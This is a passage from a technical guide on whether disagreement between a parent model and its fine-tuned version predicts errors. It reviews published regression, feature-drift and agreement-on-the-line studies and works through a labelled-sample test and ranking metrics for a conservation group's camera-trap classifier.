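Regressions are errors that label disagreement always catches, and several groups have counted them. When there are only two possible answers, the accuracies and the regression rate determine the error rate among the disagreements. The table gives that error rate for some of Echterhoff and colleagues' results and for three from *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021). Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and the larger BERT-large to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether two questions are duplicates (QQP).

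| Update | Task | Accuracy | Regressions | Error rate where the models disagree | Error rate where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | PIQA | 59.0% to 74.7% | 7.8% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | PIQA | 74.7% to 78.8% | 6.2% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | PIQA | 74.9% to 74.8% | 11.6% | 50.2% | 17.7% |
| BERT-base to BERT-large | CoLA | 82.8% to 85.4% | 3.2% | 35.5% | 12.5% |
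| BERT-base to BERT-large | MRPC | 86.0% to 87.8% | 5.9% | 43.6% | 7.4% |
| BERT-base to BERT-large | QQP | 90.8% to 91.1% | 2.8% | 47.1% | 6.5% |

Errors were two to seven times as common where the models disagreed, except in the update from the weak Phi 1. But in each of the other pairs, the old and new models started from different pre-trained networks and were about equally accurate. A fine-tuned model that is much more accurate than its parent would be wrong on a smaller share of the inputs where the two disagree.

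Regressions also occur when only the random seed changes. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base again with a different seed, between 2.3% and 4.2% of the answers became wrong, depending on the task. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) studied tasks whose answers have several linked parts. In these tasks, changing only the seed caused regressions on at least 1.55% of inputs, and across all the updates tested, regressions accounted for up to about 30% of errors.

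Yan and colleagues ran a test closer to the comparison between a parent and its fine-tuned model. They trained a network on half the pictures in each ImageNet class and then fine-tuned it on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.6% to 24.9%. Fine-tuning introduced errors on 3.3% of the test pictures, so it must have corrected errors on about 7%. The fine-tuned model was therefore wrong in at least 32% of the disagreements, and in more if the two models sometimes gave different wrong answers. That is above its 24.9% error rate on all the test pictures, so it was more likely to be wrong when the two models disagreed.

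This result doesn't depend on assumptions about shared errors, but it comes from a modest gain in accuracy with no change of setting. It also leaves open how many errors disagreement would catch. Only 13% of the fine-tuned model's errors were regressions. The parent was also wrong on the other 87%, and the regression rate doesn't show how often the two models chose the same wrong label in those cases.

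Harmon and colleagues measured repairs and regressions in language models by comparing post-trained models with their parents question by question. The table shows the results for three post-trained models as percentages of the questions. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B were trained to write out long reasoning, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had more general instruction tuning.

| Post-trained model | Questions | Repairs | Regressions | Regressions as a share of both |
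|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Mathematics | 22.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| QwQ-32B | Culture | 2.9% | 15.7% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | All | 10.3% | 5.4% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 19.3% | 7.3% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Culture | 3.9% | 25.3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All | 11.4% | 10.8% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mathematics | 35.0% | 3.3% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Culture | 2.8% | 29.0% | 91% |
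| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | All | 15.4% | 9.3% | 38% |

These figures leave out changes that Harmon and colleagues would expect from lucky guesses. For questions with $k$ options, they subtract

$$\frac{(1 - \bar{a}_{\text{before}})(1 - \bar{a}_{\text{after}})}{k - 1}$$

from both repairs and regressions, where $\bar{a}$ is the accuracy before or after post-training. An error predictor should count these changes, because a lucky guess that turns into a wrong answer is still an error. Adding the same amount back to both columns would move each share slightly towards 50%.

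If every question had four options, QwQ-32B would have been wrong on about 16% of the questions. At least a third of its disagreements were errors, so disagreement about doubled the chance of an error. In mathematics, it was wrong on about 6% of the questions, and regressions made up a similar share of the repairs and regressions combined. Disagreement in mathematics would therefore hardly raise the chance of an error unless separate errors were common.

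Disagreement between the same two models can thus produce mostly false alarms on one subject and mostly real errors on another. The culture results should be treated with some caution, though, because they come from only two sets of questions, one about sports and one about film recommendations. The parents also saw worked examples while the post-trained models didn't, which may explain some of the apparent regressions.

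Some disagreement also comes from randomness in how the models' answers were generated. Harmon and colleagues believe that INTELLECT-2, one of the models in their study, had hardly changed from its parent, yet it still showed repairs on 1.4% of questions and regressions on 1.3%. Asking each model the same question several times would help separate real changes from random ones.

### Forgetting and drift in the features

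A regression can happen because fine-tuning overwrote something useful the parent had learned. If so, large changes in a network's internal features might reveal errors. But Deng, Lin and colleagues showed that training their small transformer on new inputs could make its performance on the old ones either worse or better, depending on how the inputs had changed.

Zhang and colleagues measured feature drift in a molecular model fine-tuned to predict one electronic energy. The drift was 3.75 for familiar molecules and 6.54 for unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar molecules, the model's predictions were 3.8% worse than those of a network trained from scratch, so the features drifted more in the group where fine-tuning did harm.

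Continuing the parent's original training task during fine-tuning reduced the drift to 1.49 for familiar molecules and 1.97 for unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar molecules, the average advantage over training from scratch across eight properties rose from 5.6% to 17.1%. Predictions improved as drift fell, but the extra training data might have helped even without reducing the drift.

These figures describe whole groups of molecules, so they can't link drift to individual errors. Zhang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which treats each set of features as a cloud of points and finds the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. If fine-tuning only swapped two molecules' features, the cloud would stay the same and the distance would be zero, even though both molecules' features had changed.

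Measuring each molecule separately would not show whether drift causes the errors either. Fine-tuning may move the features of unfamiliar molecules a long way, and those molecules may also be hard to predict, without the drift causing the errors. If so, ranking by drift would be of little use to the conservation group, whose pictures all come from the same unfamiliar camera. Low drift also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a probe leaves the parent's features unchanged and still did badly on familiar molecules.

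Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured drift on individual inputs between successive versions of language models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each question, they computed the distance between the two versions' last-layer features, the KL divergence, and the change in the answer's probability. They then tested whether each measure helped predict regressions beyond what the new model's confidence could predict.

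No measure was best for every task or update. Confidence was the strongest predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while KL and changes in probability helped most often on harder mathematics and code. Combining several comparisons between the versions rarely did better than using the best one. The evidence on code is limited because one of the two test sets had only 10 to 17 regressions per update. Feature drift could be computed for only three of the five updates in the main test because the two versions in the other pairs had features of different sizes.

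The main test also left out every question that the old model got wrong. No repairs are possible among the remaining questions, so any change in the final answer is a regression. The conservation group couldn't remove its false alarms this way, because it would have to know which of the parent's answers were right. Sheng and Lu also ran a second test on all the questions, and some of the comparisons still helped.

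They also tried sending the riskiest questions back to the parent model instead of to a person. The conservation group shouldn't do this for every disagreement, because it would then always use the parent's answer and lose all the gains from fine-tuning. Using the parent's answers improves accuracy only if the selected pictures contain more regressions than repairs.

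## Testing the signal on a labelled sample

The conservation group can't tell from the published results whether disagreement will predict errors at its own camera. That depends on how many errors the two models share there and how many of the parent's errors fine-tuning corrected. The group can find out by labelling a few hundred randomly chosen pictures from the camera.

### Drawing the sample and counting errors

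The steps, in order, are:

1. Run both models on all 8,000 pictures and split the pictures by whether the two labels match. If the models disagree on 29%, there are 2,320 disagreements and 5,680 agreements.
2. Draw 200 pictures at random from each part, leaving out any used for fine-tuning.
3. Have volunteers label them without seeing either model's answer, which might influence theirs.
4. Count the repairs, regressions and separate errors among the disagreements, and the shared errors among the agreements.
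5. Compare the fine-tuned model's error rates in the two parts, with an interval for each.

The results might look like this:

| | 200 disagreements | 200 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | – | 192 |
| Repairs | 152 | – |
| Regressions | 14 | – |
| Separate errors | 34 | – |
| Shared errors | – | 8 |
| Fine-tuned model's error rate | 24% | 4% |
| 95% interval | 18.6% to 30.4% | 2.0% to 7.7% |

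These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula when there are few errors. They don't overlap, so errors are more common where the models disagree. The best estimate is that they are six times as common there, but anything from about three to twelve times would fit the sample.

To estimate the overall error rate, the group weights each part by its share of the pictures:

$$0.29 \times 0.24 + 0.71 \times 0.04 = 0.098.$$

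The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.29^2 \times \frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{200} + 0.71^2 \times \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{200}} = 0.026,$$

so the fine-tuned model is wrong on 9.8% of the pictures, give or take about 2.6 points. Forgetting the weights would give 56 errors in 400 pictures, or 14%, because disagreements make up half of the sample but only 29% of the pictures.

A simple random sample of 400 would estimate the overall rate almost as well, to within 2.9 points. But it would contain only about 116 disagreements, so the margin of error on the difference between the two error rates would grow from 6.5 points to about 8.

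The same counts show whether fine-tuning was worthwhile. Repairs outnumber regressions by 138 in the 200 disagreements, which raises accuracy over all the pictures by 20 percentage points. The parent is therefore right on about 70% of the pictures.

Scaling the sample results up to the full set gives about 557 errors among the disagreements and 227 among the agreements, so checking every disagreement would find 71% of the errors. A group that wants 97% accuracy among the agreements before leaving them unread can't rely on these results. A sample of 200 agreements would support that accuracy only if it contained at most one error.

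Camera traps often photograph the same animal several times in a few seconds, and a model tends to get all of those pictures right or all of them wrong. If the sample contains many such pictures, the intervals will be too narrow. Keeping only the first picture from each visit before splitting the sample into two parts avoids this problem.

The test needs 400 labels, but the volunteers only had time for 300. They could label 150 from each part instead, which would make the intervals about 15% wider. The labelling is also useful in itself, because the sample of 400 reveals 56 errors.

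### Why a search for errors gives the wrong error rate

Suppose the volunteers instead labelled the 300 pictures ranked most likely to be misclassified and found 100 errors. The 33% would be the error rate for those pictures, not the model's overall error rate. A better ranking would raise it without the model getting any worse. Weighting couldn't correct it, because pictures further down the ranking had no chance of being selected.

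*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this problem is by comparing 15 ways of choosing which inputs to label. The comparison covered handwritten digits, Android apps, film reviews and a steering task for self-driving cars. Some test sets were ordinary. In others, half of the inputs were corrupted, adversarial, from a later year, from a different source or drawn with a different mix of labels. With four budgets from 50 to 200 labels, this made 1,640 combinations.

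Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), one of the measures of unusual activity inside the network, found the most errors on the classification tasks. With an average of 125 labels, DSA found 105 errors, DeepGini found 59 and random selection found about 16. But the model's accuracy on the inputs DSA selected differed from its true accuracy by 73 points on average, compared with 36 points for DeepGini and 2 for random selection.

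Several methods designed to estimate accuracy also did worse than random selection. One of them, DeepEST, was off by about 23 points on classification. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that the inputs it selects include too many errors to be representative. They describe calculating accuracy directly from those inputs, so weighting them as in the camera example might have brought the estimate closer to the true accuracy.

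The rankings of the methods hardly changed with the type of shift, and for finding errors and estimating accuracy, they were also largely stable across budgets. The group still has reason to run its own test instead of simply using DSA. None of the 15 methods uses a parent model, so the comparison doesn't show whether disagreement would do better. A method that leads in one experiment can also fall behind in another. In Abbasishahkoo and colleagues' experiment, surprise adequacy measures were the best baseline in at most 6 of 92 cases.

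### Whether disagreement adds anything to confidence

Error rates of 24% and 4% show that disagreement predicts errors. They don't show that the group needs it, because the fine-tuned model may already be less confident on the same pictures. The group can check by also splitting the labelled pictures into low and high confidence, at a cut-off it chose beforehand. Here are two possible results, both with 48 errors among the disagreements and 8 among the agreements:

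| | Disagreement adds information | Disagreement adds almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, models disagree | 40 errors in 120 (33%) | 47 errors in 150 (31%) |
| Low confidence, models agree | 5 errors in 40 (13%) | 6 errors in 20 (30%) |
| High confidence, models disagree | 8 errors in 80 (10%) | 1 error in 50 (2%) |
| High confidence, models agree | 3 errors in 160 (2%) | 2 errors in 180 (1%) |
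| Errors found with 300 new labels, using low confidence | 72 | 93 |
| Errors found with 300 new labels, using disagreement | 72 | 72 |
| Errors found with 300 new labels, using both | 100 | 94 |

The last three rows assume that the volunteers choose at random among the pictures that meet the condition. In the first case, they find 72 errors using either confidence or disagreement alone, and 100 using both. In the second, pictures with similar confidence are about equally likely to be misclassified whether or not the models agree, so using disagreement as well as confidence helps the volunteers find one more error.

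A cut-off wastes information, because a model's confidence can rank the pictures on each side of it. Logistic regression can use the full range:

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 m + \beta_2 g)}},$$

where $m$ is the fine-tuned model's margin and $g$ is 1 if the models disagree and 0 otherwise. The group could replace $g$ with a graded measure such as relative support. When fitting and scoring the formula, it should count each labelled disagreement as 11.6 pictures and each labelled agreement as 28.4, because that is how many each one represents.

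The group needs to fit the formula on some labelled pictures and score it on others. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) is a good example to follow. It compares the margin alone, a disagreement score alone and logistic combinations. In that paper, disagreement means how much a classifier's answer varies when the X-ray is slightly altered. The paper fits the coefficients on data from 3,080 patients and evaluates performance on data from another 3,081 patients and from other hospitals. Splitting by patient keeps one person's X-rays from appearing in both sets. Similarly, the group should keep pictures from the same visit in the same set.

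This matters even with two simple signals. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends a standard measure to pairs of scores, each with its own threshold, and considers many combinations of thresholds. As the paper notes, adding a second score can then never make the result worse. That is fine for comparing the best each system could achieve, but it can't show the group whether disagreement helps, because even a useless second score would pass. The group has to fix its thresholds before looking at the pictures used for scoring. If it tries six measures of disagreement, it also has to choose which one to report before looking at those pictures.

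Half of the 400 labelled pictures would contain about 28 errors, too few to tell a slightly better ranking from luck. The group can use all 56 errors by fitting on each half in turn, scoring on the other and averaging the results. The group could then probably detect a difference like the one in the first column, where the error rate among low-confidence pictures is 21 points higher when the models disagree, with a margin of about 13 points. It couldn't detect an improvement from 93 errors to 94, but an improvement that small wouldn't justify running a second model.

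### Measuring the quality of a ranking

The ranking score on which guessing gets 0.5 is called AUROC, and it counts ties as half. Label disagreement produces many ties. In the example, it flags 71% of the errors and 24% of the correct answers, which gives

$$\frac{1 + 0.71 - 0.24}{2} = 0.73.$$

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors that language models make when using software tools, recommends AUROC for comparing models with different error rates because the balance of right and wrong answers doesn't affect it. For the same reason, a good AUROC doesn't show how many of the flagged pictures will be errors. To find that out, the group needs to test relative coverage at 300 labels.

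A system that abstains needs a measure of the answers it lets through. If it accepts the $k$ pictures it trusts most, the risk $R_k$ is the error rate among them. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages this over every possible cut-off:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k.$$

A yes-or-no signal leaves many pictures tied, so the result could depend on the order in which a computer lists them. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the expected risk when tied pictures are ordered at random.

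*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises AURC because a single error that the system trusts highly can affect it too much. It proposes counting accepted errors as a share of all pictures, not just of the accepted ones. The average over all cut-offs, called AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1 - \mathrm{AUROC}) \times \mathrm{acc} \times (1 - \mathrm{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{acc})^2.$$

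The table gives all four measures for label disagreement in the example. Lower is better for AURC and AUGRC.

| Measure | Random order | Label disagreement | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Test relative coverage, 300 labels | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| AUGRC | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.005 |

All of these metrics treat every error alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even if one makes more serious mistakes. The people running the squirrel feeder should therefore count the red squirrels labelled grey separately and check how many of them each signal flags.

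An AUROC of 0.73 is unlikely to beat the fine-tuned model's own confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested two kinds of network on six image datasets, using the highest class probability as the confidence score. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.96 on ordinary test pictures, and 0.88 for one network and 0.80 for the other on camera-trap pictures. Disagreement can still help with a lower AUROC if it catches errors that confidence misses.

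In the same study, Jaeger and colleagues found that none of the published methods they tested beat simple softmax scores across a realistic range of shifts, although some did better when the pictures came from entirely new classes. On camera-trap pictures from a shifted setting, one network's highest probability had an AURC of 0.070, while ConfidNet, an extra network trained to predict the classifier's confidence in the true class, had a worse AURC of 0.144. None of the methods compared a fine-tuned model with its parent, but the result is a good reason to use confidence as the baseline that disagreement has to beat.

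Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure because some methods change the classifier. ConfidNet ranked errors better than a rival method on two datasets, but the rival made the classifier more accurate and so left fewer errors undetected. Measuring disagreement doesn't change the fine-tuned model's answers, so this problem doesn't arise, and the group can compare its signals by AUROC and by how many errors they find.

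The group also has to stop top probabilities from rounding to exactly 1, because rounding can make confidence a worse predictor of errors and so make disagreement look more useful than it is. For one network on small photographs, rounding at the usual 32-bit precision lowered the AUROC of confidence from 0.949 to 0.859. Jaeger and colleagues advise converting the logits to 64-bit precision or dividing them by a temperature before applying softmax.

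### Why unlabelled disagreement isn't enough

For some pairs of models, the disagreement rate alone closely indicates the error rate, without any labelling. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained copies of the same network from different random starting weights, with the data in a different order or on different data, and compared the copies' answers on unlabelled pictures.

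Two copies that are each wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of the pictures could disagree on a share between 0 and $2\epsilon$, depending on how much their errors overlap. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to $\epsilon$. On small photographs, copies with different starting weights and different training data disagreed on 34.8% and were wrong on 33.6%. Copies that differed only in the order of the same training data disagreed on 30.2% and were wrong on 33.5%.

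Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. Suppose 80% of a large set of copies label a certain group of pictures "animal" and the other 20% "empty". If the set is calibrated, 80% of those pictures do contain animals. Two copies chosen at random disagree with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32.$$

A randomly chosen copy is wrong with the same probability, because the correct labels split 80 to 20, just as the copies' answers do.

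Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this argument is circular. It works only if the copies are calibrated on the new pictures, and checking that requires labels. They point out that anyone who has those labels could use them to measure the error rate directly. They also tested 25 networks on pictures like the training set and on a shifted set. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose and was worse overall on the shifted set, so the explanation is weakest on the pictures the group cares about most.

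Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels. They found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and Kirsch and Gal saw the same pattern. The objection is more to Jiang and colleagues' explanation than to the pattern itself. But if nobody can predict when the pattern will hold, the group can't rely on it at a new camera.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, offer a way to check from unlabelled data. They take many networks and plot each pair's agreement in the new setting against its agreement in the old one. If the points fall on a straight line, the networks' accuracies usually fall on nearly the same line:

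$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and applying it brings the points closer to a straight line. The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ come from the agreement rates, so only measuring the old accuracy requires labels. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2, a network that was 95% accurate in the old setting should be about 87% accurate in the new one.

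Where the points fell on a line, the better version of this method was usually within about 2 points of the true accuracy, and within 4 at worst. The raw agreement rate was off by 3 to 9 points as an estimate on the same datasets. Unfortunately for the group, camera traps were one of the two settings in the main comparison where the points didn't fall on a line, and the method was off by about 5 points there. The true error rate is 9.8%, so an estimate that could fall anywhere between 5% and 15% wouldn't be much use.

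The method needs at least three models whose errors differ enough. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that this is harder to achieve with models fine-tuned from one parent. Models that differed only in the order or selection of their training data agreed too often on shifted inputs. The only reliable approach was to give each model a new final layer with random starting weights. For corrupted photographs, the resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy, compared with 37% when only the data order varied.

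Saxena and colleagues also found that the method wasn't reliable for different pre-trained models used without fine-tuning. They warn against relying on agreement alone to check accuracy in a new setting. They left the camera-trap data out of their main comparison because its agreement rates didn't follow a line closely enough.

All of this work uses models that play similar roles. A parent and its fine-tuned model have different roles, because fine-tuning is meant to make one better than the other. In the group's example, the two models disagree on 29% of the pictures, while the fine-tuned model is wrong on about 10%. Two copies each wrong on 9.8% could disagree on at most 19.6%. With a parent that is wrong on 30%, the disagreement rate could be from about 20% to 40%, and most of the disagreement reflects the parent's errors.

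The group can still use the disagreement rate to decide when to repeat the test. If the rate rises from 29% to 40% the next winter, the pictures have probably changed, though not necessarily in a way that makes the fine-tuned model less accurate. The volunteers would need to label a new sample to find out.

### Deciding what to do

Disagreement has to pass two tests. Errors must be more common where the models disagree, and on held-out pictures, using both disagreement and confidence must find more errors than using confidence alone. If the second test is inconclusive, it is simpler to rank by confidence, which doesn't require keeping and running the parent.

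| What the labelled sample shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Regressions outnumber repairs | Use the parent or fine-tune again before building an error predictor |
| Errors are clearly rarer where the models disagree | Drop disagreement as a warning sign; test whether agreement improves a ranking by confidence |
| The two error rates are too close to tell apart | Drop disagreement, or label more pictures if a small difference would be worth having |
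| Errors are more common where the models disagree, but confidence alone finds as many | Drop disagreement and rank by confidence |
| Confidence and disagreement together find more errors than confidence alone | Combine them |
| Errors are more common where the models disagree, and the models give only their top answers | Use disagreement by itself |
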